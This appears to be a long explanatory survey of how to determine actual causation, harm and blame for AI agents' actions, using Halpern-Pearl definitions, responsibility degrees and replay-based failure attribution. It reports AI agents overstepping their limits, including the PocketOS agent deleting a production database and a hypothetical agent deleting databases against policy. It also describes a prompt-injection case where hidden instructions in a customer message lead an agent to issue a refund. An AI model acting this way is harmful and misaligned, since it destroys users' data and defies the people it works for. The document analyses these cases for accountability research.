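### Should norms affect a causal verdict?

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering is meant to cover both meanings, and that they distinguish the two informally in their examples. The meanings can conflict, as when an agent deletes databases every week in breach of company policy, which makes the deletions usual but forbidden.

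An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock cite, suggests that people's causal judgements depend on norms. In the experiment's scenario, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to take them. The receptionist then can't write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. If either person had not taken a pen, there would have been no problem, so the equations don't explain the difference.

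Halpern and Hitchcock explain it by grading causes. A cause's best witness is the most normal imagined world that shows it to be a cause, and the more normal that world is, the better the cause. A world in which the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than one in which the assistant does, so the professor's taking a pen is the better cause.

This account makes causation depend on values, social rules and context, and one objection is that causation should be a fact about the world. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part is in the equations, which describe what would happen under interventions, and that the ordering does not change these facts. Claims of actual causation serve a narrower purpose, such as attributing responsibility or finding what to correct, and norms are relevant to that. Halpern and Hitchcock add that people can criticize an ordering rationally, and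 that a lawyer who relied on one would have to argue for it.

This is a reasonable account of how people talk about causes, but it gives a doubtful answer when a required safeguard works. Suppose the agent does send a destructive command, and the filter, which company policy requires to be on at all times, blocks it. The filter is a but-for cause of the records' survival. Yet a world with the filter off is less normal than the actual one, so the filter doesn't count as a cause under this account. A referee raised a similar worry, that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock welcome that result for background conditions such as the oxygen in an ordinary fire, but it is much harder to accept for a filter that has just stopped a deletion.

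An investigator also risks counting a norm twice. A rule against deleting databases might help make the deletion count as a cause, and the investigator might then blame the agent both for causing the loss and for breaking the rule. It seems cleaner to leave norms out of the causal verdict and apply them when assigning blame.

### Adding a variable instead

Halpern and Hitchcock also mention a repair that needs no norms, and call it arguably preferable. It adds a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralized any poison. For the filter, the new variable is K, which is 1 if the filter blocks a command:

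- K = min(1 − C, G)
- R = max(C, K)

On a quiet night, C = 1, G = 1, K = 0 and R = 1. If we freeze K at 0 and set C ← 0, the records are lost, so the absence of a destructive command is a cause by itself. The filter is not part of any cause, because any set of variables that includes it contains a smaller set that is enough. On a night when the filter blocks a command, setting G ← 0 loses the records, so the filter is a cause. Most people would want these verdicts, and K is easy to find in a log.

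The new variable doesn't help with the staged test, because the filter did block a command in that test. An investigator must either appeal to normality or accept that the filter caused the records to survive a danger that existed only because the filter was on. Accepting this is not absurd, as long as nobody counts the test as a prevented incident.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, regard this dependence on the model as the most severe problem with the Halpern-Pearl account. In their example, a robot picks up two objects one after the other, and the outcome is that it holds at least one of them. As with the thrown rocks, the first action counts as the cause only if the modeller adds variables that record which action achieved the outcome. Liu and Belle say this seems like cheating.

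The complaint is weaker against K, because K represents a separate event, as do the variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock add that some choices of variables give no well-defined equations, which counts against those choices, but that a suitable choice has an objectively correct set of equations.

A good model also needs a variable for every serious candidate cause, because only endogenous variables can be causes. Halpern notes that modellers can usually leave out oxygen when explaining a fire, but might need to include it for fires on Mount Everest. None of this guarantees a single best model, but an investigator can add variables from the log and check whether the verdict changes.

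### Rival definitions on the same cases

Legal scholars address overdetermination and pre-emption with the NESS test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some set of actual events was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without this event. In the forest fire, lightning alone is enough, so it is a cause by itself and not just part of one.

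The difficulty is in defining "sufficient". Suppose a set of events is sufficient if setting those events by intervention guarantees the outcome in every context. In the database model, the records are gone by morning in every context, so even the empty set is sufficient. The deletion is therefore not a necessary element of any sufficient set.

Halpern therefore requires strong sufficiency, meaning the outcome must still follow when we also hold any other actual facts fixed. The empty set now fails, because if S is held at 0, the records survive in the context where the agent does not delete them. The set containing only A = 1 passes, so the deletion is a cause. The NESS test gets this result by holding S = 0 fixed, as the Halpern-Pearl definition did.

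This version of the test agrees with the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition on every example in the 2005 paper. It also shares that definition's problem with the antidote, which counts as a full cause unless the model represents whether any poison was neutralized. It has a weakness of its own. If officials would have called off an election in bad weather, no set of votes is sufficient for victory in every context, so by this test nothing caused the victory. Halpern proposes considering only some contexts, which means the modeller must also choose which ones to include.

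The philosopher Sander Beckers has combined the NESS test with a requirement that the cause made a difference compared with an alternative. His definition uses only the equations, so it can't distinguish the antidote from the lightning either.

Other researchers use the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, build on a definition in which the primary cause is the action in a sequence that made the effect true, provided that no later action made it false again. Under this definition, the agent's deletion is the primary cause, whatever the script would have done.

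This definition covers only effects that were false at the start. If the victim was alive all along, it doesn't count the idle antidote as a cause of survival, and if the records were always intact, it doesn't count the idle filter as a cause of their staying intact. But for the same reason, it doesn't count a filter as a cause even when the filter really blocks a command.

The definition also counts an earlier action as an indirect cause if it made the primary cause possible, which can look strange. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the cooling system of a nuclear plant fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being down. The repair is an indirect cause because the system could not have failed again while it was still down.

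Liu and Belle's own definition removes an opening stretch of the actions, drops any later actions that have become impossible, and asks whether the effect still occurs. The cause is the shortest stretch whose removal prevents the effect, provided that the effect held from the end of that stretch onward. They present the definition as less dependent on modelling choices, but it still depends on what counts as an action. If the log of the database story lists only the agent's deletion, the deletion is the cause. If the log also lists the script's run at 02:10, which found nothing to delete, removing only the agent's deletion lets the script delete the records, so the cause is both actions together.

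Some philosophers conclude that no single definition is adequate. Ned Hall argued in 2004 that people use two concepts of causation, dependence and production. The agent's deletion produced the loss, although the loss did not depend on it. When a filter blocks a command, the records' survival depends on the filter, although the filter produces nothing. On this pluralist view, the useful question is which concept a particular law or contract requires. It should be settled in advance, because otherwise each side in a dispute will choose the concept that favours it.

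Halpern and Hitchcock keep one definition but let the ordering vary. They use the example of flowers that die when a neighbour doesn't water them to show that different orderings can represent four positions from the literature: omissions are never causes, always causes, causes of a secondary kind, or causes only when someone had a duty to act.

### Counterfactuals without interventions

In recent work, Halpern and Pass separate the definition from structural equations. They let the modeller start from any theory of counterfactuals, and they allow causes that the older definition can't express, such as "A or B happened" or "the agent believed that this was a test copy".

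The facts that an investigator may hold fixed must come from a specified language. Without this restriction, every event would pass the counterfactual condition for every outcome. Suppose that A and B both happened. We could hold fixed the true statement "either A happened or B did not". If A had not happened and this statement were still true, B would not have happened. Halpern and Pass prove that if the language allows only combinations of simple facts about the variables, their definition gives the same verdicts in causal models as the 2015 version, so the antidote remains part of a cause.

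Their approach also allows backtracking, where an imagined change implies that something earlier was different. For example, someone might say that if the agent had not deleted the database, the disk must have had enough space. The job would then have finished anyway, so the deletion would not be a but-for cause of its finishing. An investigator can restore the usual verdict by holding fixed that the disk was full.

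Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, prove that Halpern's definition can be stated without interventions. Their version uses the possible states most similar to the actual one, as in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Because it is equivalent to Halpern's, it gives the same doubtful answers.

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) addresses a different limitation, in how structural causal models treat chance. In these models, the actual and imagined worlds share all their background noise by definition. The paper lets the modeller decide how much the worlds share, from nothing to everything. Suppose an agent chooses commands partly at random, and a one-in-a-thousand draw made it delete a database. If we ask what it would have done with a slightly different prompt, a model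 with shared randomness may repeat the unlucky draw, while one with independent randomness makes a deletion very unlikely. Someone has to choose how much randomness the worlds share before any definition of actual cause can give an answer.

### Where the definitions agree

Most of these disputes involve a backup, a second sufficient event, an idle safeguard or an omission. In the PocketOS deletion, according to the published account, nothing else was about to wipe the data. The data would have remained without the agent's call, so the call was a but-for cause and a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. It also passes the NESS test in any ordinary model of the event. Considering normality doesn't change the result, because a night without the deletion is more normal than one with it. In the situation calculus, the call is the primary cause of the loss, provided the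 sequence of actions ends before Railway restored the data.

An investigator can therefore start with the but-for test and use the disputed definitions only if that test fails, or if someone wants to dismiss a but-for cause as a mere background condition. A harm will often have several but-for causes. If a confirmation step would have stopped the agent's call, then the lack of one in Railway's interface was also a but-for cause of the loss.

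## How are actual causes found in the record of a learning agent?

The database model contains a single decision, but real agents make long series of decisions, often alongside other agents, and each decision affects later ones. A log records what the agents did, but testing for actual causes also requires knowing what they would have done if an earlier step had been different. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes how to build a causal model for working this out.

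### Turning a run into equations

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard model of several agents acting under uncertainty. At each time step, every agent observes part of the world's state and acts, and the actions together determine how likely each next state is. An agent's information state contains whatever the agent bases its decisions on, such as a memory of past observations. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

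Probabilities are not enough to determine what would have happened on one occasion. Suppose that calls to either of two servers fail half the time, and that an agent calls server 1 and the call fails. If the same network fault always brings down both servers, a call to server 2 would have failed too. But if exactly one server is down at any moment, which is consistent with the same failure rates, a call to server 2 would have succeeded.

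Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by moving all the chance into separate noise variables. Every state, observation, information state and action becomes an endogenous variable with a deterministic equation. The equations for the state S and for the action A of agent i have the form

Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Aᵢ,ₜ = h(Iᵢ,ₜ, U′ᵢ,ₜ)

where Aₜ₋₁ stands for all the agents' previous actions, I for an information state, and U and U′ for noise. The noise variables are exogenous, so their values make up the context, and each context produces exactly one run. To replay a run with a different action, we intervene on that action and solve the equations again with the same noise values. Later actions can change too, because the agents now observe different things.

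Many sets of equations fit the same probabilities, so someone still has to choose one. The 2022 paper uses a Gumbel-Max model, in which each possible result gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the result with the highest score occurs. Drawing the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution makes each result occur with the right probability. A replay keeps the same random numbers, though the probabilities may change. The result can therefore change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the recorded result. In the server example no probability changes, so the model implies that server 2 would have failed too. The model is a sensible default, but this implication is wrong if exactly one server is always down.

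Nobody observes the random numbers behind a real run, but the record narrows them down, since they must have given the recorded results the highest scores. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, draw several sets of random numbers that fit the record, analyse the run under each set and average the answers. The 2022 experiments did not need this step because the researchers had simulated the runs and knew every random number.

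### What each agent knew when it acted

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that in such sequences, both the but-for test and the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition sometimes pick out the wrong actions. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and poisons it at each chance unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The but-for test therefore gives only a joint cause, the first poisoning together with the later decision not to poison. It is strange to count the decision not to poison as part of the cause of death. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer, because it allows the second action to be held fixed, and the first poisoning alone is then the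 cause.

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong answer in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in the wine, and it works only against poison in the same drink. The bodyguard chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, killing the victim. If we hold the poison's location fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

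The paper's own definition starts from a minimal set of actions that could have been changed to prevent the outcome. It then compares the information each agent had in the actual run with the information it would have had in a run with those actions changed. An action in the set belongs to the cause if the agent's information state is the same in both runs, and to the contingency if it differs.

In the water example, the minimal set contains both of the assassin's actions. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, so the second action is a contingency and the first poisoning is the cause. In the example with two drinks, changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim. A set that also includes the bodyguard's action is not minimal, so the bodyguard's action is not a cause.

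This definition does not change the verdict on the deleted database. If we treat the faulty script as an agent that checks for the database before acting, the minimal set contains the deletion and the script's inaction. The script's check would have given a different result if the agent had not deleted the database, so the script's inaction is the contingency and the deletion is the cause. The staged test of the safety filter has the same structure, so the filter still counts as a cause of the records' survival.

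Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the definitions disagree by simulating Goofspiel, a card game in which two teams of two players bid cards for prizes. They analysed 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, all of which the agents' team had lost or drawn. With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition placed two or more actions in a cause even though the agent's information would have been different, and the but-for test did so for three or more. The paper proposed the standard by which it counted these as errors, so the counts don't show which definition is right.

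The simulation also showed that the outcome of even a short game can have many causes. In a five-card game that ended 0–0, a search using the new definition found 19 combinations of a cause and a witness, even though it covered only sets of up to four actions. An investigator therefore often can't use the definition to identify the one action that lost a game.

### Degrees of responsibility

When an outcome has many causes, it is natural to ask how much each one mattered. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to

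1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before a change to this event would make a difference. An event that is not a cause, or part of one, has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. If any one of the six supporters had switched, the candidate would have lost, so k = 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters must switch before one more switch decides the result, so k = 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the other, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Two AI agents that publish the same medical file at the same moment each have degree 1/2.

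In the version for several agents, an agent's degree of responsibility is m/n, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in a cause and n is the total number of actions in that cause and its contingency. If there are several causes, the agent's degree is the highest of these values. For the deleted database, the cause and the contingency each contain one action, so the agent's degree is 1/2. It seems odd that a script that deleted nothing should halve the agent's responsibility. If only departures from what actually happened counted as changes, the degree would be 1, because the contingency leaves the script inactive, as it actually was.

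An agent's policy can also lower its own degree of responsibility. If the assassin would have poisoned the water only at the first chance, changing that one action saves the victim, so the degree is 1. If the assassin would have tried again, the second attempt is added to the contingency and the degree falls to 1/2. By the same rule, an AI agent that retries every blocked deletion would be less responsible for a deletion than one that gives up. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive to retry by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of n, which makes the degree 1 in both assassin cases.

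They also propose methods that average over all of an agent's causes instead of using only the highest-valued one. In the 0–0 game, taking more information into account changed which agent had the larger degree. At first it was the agent with the simplest single explanation, but once the methods counted all the ways of winning, it was the partner, who had more of them. The number k has a clear meaning, but the choice among these averages is harder to defend, and a court or company would need to make it before knowing whom it favours. Unlike the degree of blameworthiness, none of these degrees depends on what an agent believed or what it would have had to give up to act differently.

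### Searching when there are too many combinations

Checking every combination of alternative actions soon takes too long, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that mostly explores the options that have scored best so far. Along each path through the tree, the program picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, and then either stops or adds another change. It replays the game with these changes and scores them by the responsibility they would imply for the agents and by how close the losing team came to winning. Once a set of changes alters the outcome, the program discards larger sets that contain it, because they can't be minimal.

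The program was tested on three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with the search again limited to sets of up to four actions. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

The results were worse when the program had to infer the random draws behind a game. Using ten sets of draws that fitted each record, it came within 0.25 of the correct degrees in more than 75% of runs. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation would not always reduce the error, because a record may fit several sets of draws that imply different degrees.

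Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, apply the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition directly and aim to find all the causes of an outcome. Their basic algorithm is a beam search that starts with changes to single variables, keeps the most promising ones, adds another variable to each and repeats. It doesn't require the equations, only whether the outcome still occurs after a given intervention and how close it came to not occurring. A simulator can supply both, but someone has to design the measure of closeness for each problem.

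If the investigator also has the causal graph, another algorithm works backwards from the outcome. It searches for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then repeatedly replaces parts of each cause with the variables that affect those parts.

Reyd and colleagues tested both algorithms on models in which up to ten attackers try to steal a computer's master key. They scored the overlap between the causes found and the true causes from 0 to 100. Working backwards improved the overlap by up to 90 points over the plain beam search and needed at least 56% fewer model evaluations. With ten attackers, an exact version found every cause in about 1.2 seconds. For models that involve chance, a third algorithm reruns only the interventions whose effect is still unclear. This cut the number of evaluations by up to 37% and reduced the overlap by less than 3% at worst.

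These results depend on having the right graph. On 300 small random models, the exact backward search found all the causes even when the graph contained false arrows, although it took longer. When up to one arrow into each variable was missing, it solved only 40% of the models, and when up to two were missing, only 14%. An investigator who is unsure whether one of an agent's steps affected another should therefore include the arrow.

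### Reading the logs of language-model agents

When a group of language-model agents fails at a task, an investigator may have only the log, without the simulator and known rules that come with a card game. A common approach is to have another language model read the log and identify the step that went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests how well methods can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed tasks from 127 systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

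The decisive error is defined as the earliest step that passes a but-for test, meaning that correcting it would have prevented the failure. When two errors were each enough to ruin the task, neither passes the test, so no decisive error is identified. The annotators also judged from the logs what a correction would have done, rather than measuring it, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

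Disagreement is even greater when annotators work independently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how three experts, recruited after interviews and trial annotations, separately examined 289 logs for the MP-Bench benchmark. Each expert marked every step they thought had led to the failure and explained why. They disagreed about the steps in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first faults an early step, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

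In and colleagues conclude that language models had scored badly mainly because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled a model's answers several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had named. The experts' disagreement is partly about how the agents ought to have worked, which cannot be settled by rerunning them. But the theory also implies that a single failure can have several causes, so two experts who name different steps may both be right.

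Judges do better when they have better access to evidence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the TraceElephant benchmark, reports that judges' attribution accuracy improved by up to 76.5% when they saw the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests while it investigates. The best version came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to defects in the task and to produce made-up but plausible defences of the agent.

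But agreement with people is not evidence that a step caused the failure, and patterns across many logs can also mislead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined a set of attacks on AI agents in which 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services. The benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the high share doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the paper found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

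Researchers can get reliable labels by creating the failure themselves, because they know which error they inserted. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 labels made by replaying a run up to a chosen step, inserting one error and letting the agents continue. Such errors may not resemble the ones that agents make unprompted.

### Rerunning a step with fresh randomness

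*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses an experiment instead of a judge. Its program restores what the agent had seen before a given step, has the same model choose again, and runs the task forward many times. If the harm becomes much rarer, the outcome was sensitive to that step. The program can also force a particular action, alter a tool's response, edit the history or swap the model.

Drawing an early step again also redraws every step after it, so an early step can seem to matter only because a later one changed. For example, a customer's message might contain hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the money and issues the refund. Rerunning from the harmless lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup appears to matter. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a fresh draw still has a statistically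 clear effect. Here that is the decision, since the agent is already committed by the next step.

When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the program uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the effect between them. For each step, it averages how much fixing that step at its recorded action adds to the effect, across all the orders in which the steps could be fixed. Shah tested this on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The correct total effect was 0.91, which corresponds to a chance of 0.3 that each step goes wrong when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Rerunning from the earlier step gives an effect of 0.91 and rerunning from the later one gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so adding the two would overstate the total. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to 0 for an irrelevant third step.

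Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools. An investigator can't safely repeat a deletion on a live database, so a real case would need a faithful copy of the systems involved.

Rerunning the agent with fresh randomness gives an estimate of how likely the harm was after each choice. These estimates can put bounds on the chance that the recorded action was a but-for cause of the harm, even though they do not show what would have happened with the recorded run's random draws. Suppose that from the same starting point, the harm follows the recorded action 80% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. The harm would then happen either way in at most 10% of cases, so the chance that the recorded action was a but-for cause is at least 70/80, or about 88%. If the harm followed the alternative 60% of the time, the chance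 would be between 25% and 50%, which is too low to conclude that the action was one.

### Holding the randomness fixed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want stronger evidence for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. They propose that the investigator restore the agent and its environment partway through the run, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. They also ask for a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely a restored run matches the original when nothing has been changed. They found several methods that rerun agents, but none that reported this measurement.

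A run restarted from a saved state can differ from the original if the state doesn't record how far the program had read through its sequence of random numbers. In one experiment, researchers used a fixed script in place of a language model, in an environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states without that position, then restored them. When 5% of calls failed, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and when 20% failed, it differed in 20. Once the researchers saved the position too, all 24 continuations matched.

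Two simpler checks would have missed the problem. One is to compare the five restored copies of each state with one another, but these always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. The other is to see whether the final grade changed, but it never did because the script retried each call until it succeeded.

With a hosted language model, the investigator may not be able to control the randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model run by another company, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. The sample is small, but Shah also notes that hosted models' responses vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because of rounding and the way providers process requests in batches.

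Even a saved random seed does not fully determine what an agent would have done with a different history. Suppose a program divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, each as long as that action's probability, and picks a random point to choose the action. In the recorded run, "delete" covers 0 to 0.3, "wait" covers the rest, and the point is 0.2, so the agent deletes. With a different history, the probabilities are 0.3 for "ask", 0.3 for "delete" and 0.4 for "wait". The same point makes the agent ask if "ask" comes first on the line, but delete if "delete" comes first. The order of the segments doesn't affect the probabilities, but it can change what the agent would have done. A claim about what the agent would have done therefore needs an assumption about how the random draws carry over to the different history, such as the Gumbel-Max model.

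The methods differ in what they can support:

| Method | What stays the same | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the log | Nobody reruns anything | A hypothesis about the cause |
| Rerun with fresh randomness | The state before the step | How likely the outcome was after each choice, and limits on the chance of a but-for cause |
| Replay with the same randomness | The state and the random draws | Whether the outcome would have occurred in this run, given an assumption about how the draws carry over |

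Only the replay with the same randomness directly tests a claim of actual causation. Reruns with fresh randomness can support one when the outcome's probabilities after each choice are far apart, and they work as well as the replay when the outcome is certain after each choice. With either method, the investigator must also hold other events fixed where pre-emption is possible. In the database story, for example, if the investigator removes the deletion but doesn't stop the script, the loss still occurs in every rerun.

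For PocketOS, the agent's own account suggests that the credential mismatch led to the deletion. An investigator could test this by building a copy of the company's systems and running the agent on it many times, with and without the mismatch. Because the model is hosted, the investigator probably couldn't replay the original run exactly, but could estimate how likely the deletion was in each case. That could still be enough to identify the mismatch as a cause, if the agent often deleted the data with the mismatch and almost never without it.

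## When does causing an outcome amount to harm or blame?

In the database story, the agent's deletion caused both the loss of the records and the completion of the job, and nobody would object to the completed job. Showing that the agent caused an outcome is therefore not enough to show that it harmed anyone or deserves blame. Harm depends on how the affected person fared compared with some alternative, while blame depends on what the agent expected when it acted and what it could have done instead. Researchers have defined both with causal models and disagree mostly about which alternatives to compare.

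### Harm compared with a default action

Many philosophers hold that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this view into a formula. They compare how well the person fared with how well she would have fared under a default action, such as a doctor's giving a placebo. If u is her actual utility and u\* is her utility under the default action, then

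harm = the expected value of max(0, u\* − u)

benefit = the expected value of max(0, u − u\*)

The utility here is the affected person's, not the agent's. The formulas use expected values because an investigator is often unsure what the default action would have caused.

The paper's first example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Doctors can choose between two treatments, and a patient's utility is 1 if she survives and 0 if she dies. The default is no treatment.

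| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |

Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have died untreated, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills the fifth of patients who are allergic to it. In the paper's model, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, so half of these patients would have lived without treatment, and the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. We can't infer this difference from survival rates alone, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated.

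Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, and this gain is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept extra harm whenever it comes with as much extra benefit. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain.

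Aversion to harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, and can multiply it by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to whatever the market returns. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the trade, and if it dislikes variance enough, it cancels the investment. It treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than if it had done nothing.

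Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can have a best policy that does needless harm after some change in how outcomes depend on actions, even if the agent is retrained. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least as much expected utility and caused less harm. The theorem doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a change.

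### Choosing a dose

The paper's main application is to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm and lose only 2% of the drug's effect.

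In these percentages, "harm" means that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The expected harm was also already small at the lower dose. If it were more than a hundredth of the expected improvement at 17.3 mg, a penalty of λ = 100 would have made giving no drug the better choice. The calculation also assumes that a single random term fixes each patient's response at every dose, which no trial can check. The example shows that the method works on a realistic model, but a doctor could not use it to set doses without adding side effects to the utility.

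### Harm as an outcome below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, require that the action was an actual cause of the bad outcome, using the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. They also replace the default action with a default utility d, which represents how well the person could expect to fare. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

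- H1: Her actual utility is lower than d.
- H2: There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if a third condition holds as well:

- H3: The outcome that would really have followed from the alternative is at least as good for her as the actual one.

H2, unlike H3, allows an investigator to freeze other variables at their actual values, which matters in cases of pre-emption. Richens and colleagues discuss an example in which Alice steals a man's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. The equations are the same as for the deleted database, with Alice as the agent and Eve as the script.

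In the database example, let the customer's utility be 1 with the records and 0 without them. The default action is to leave the database alone, and the default utility is 1.

| Definition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | The agent waits and the script deletes the records | Harm of 0 |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | The agent waits and the script stays inactive, as it actually did | Harm of 1 |
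| Beckers and colleagues | The deletion caused the loss, and 0 is below the default of 1 | Harm, and strict harm |

The simple formula gives 0 because it relies on the but-for test. Richens and colleagues calculate the direct harm with a more general formula that counts only the effects along chosen paths in the causal graph. Leaving out the path from the deletion to the script keeps S at 0, as the Halpern-Pearl definition did.

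### Where the two accounts disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that nothing in the general formula determines which paths to choose, so a modeller can adjust the paths until the result looks right. Richens and colleagues reply that direct and total harm are answers to different questions, and that people want different answers even when the equations are the same. In one of their examples, a thief takes $1 from a man, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, a sniper painlessly kills a captive whose captor is about to torture him to death. They use direct harm for the thief, which gives 1. Because the sniper fired to prevent the torture, they use total harm for her, which gives 0.

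Most people would agree with both verdicts, but choosing between them now depends on why the agent acted, which an investigator may not know. Beckers and colleagues' definition classifies both cases as harm but not strict harm, and leaves any excuse to be argued later.

Their example is an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path. A crash is 8 seconds away, and the system allows the driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. He is slightly hurt. Let his utility be 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car. If we hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the steering, so the steering harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without holding that fact fixed, he would have hit the car and fared worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the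 harm was justified. The driver replies that the system had a third option, alerting him, and that he would then have swerved around the car. If he is right, the harm was strict. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it reduces the dispute to whether he would have avoided the car, which evidence could help answer.

Richens and colleagues think that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In one of their counterexamples, an officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed him. This is a real difficulty with the definition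 of causation. The bodyguard who put the antidote in the wrong drink was a cause of death for the same reason.

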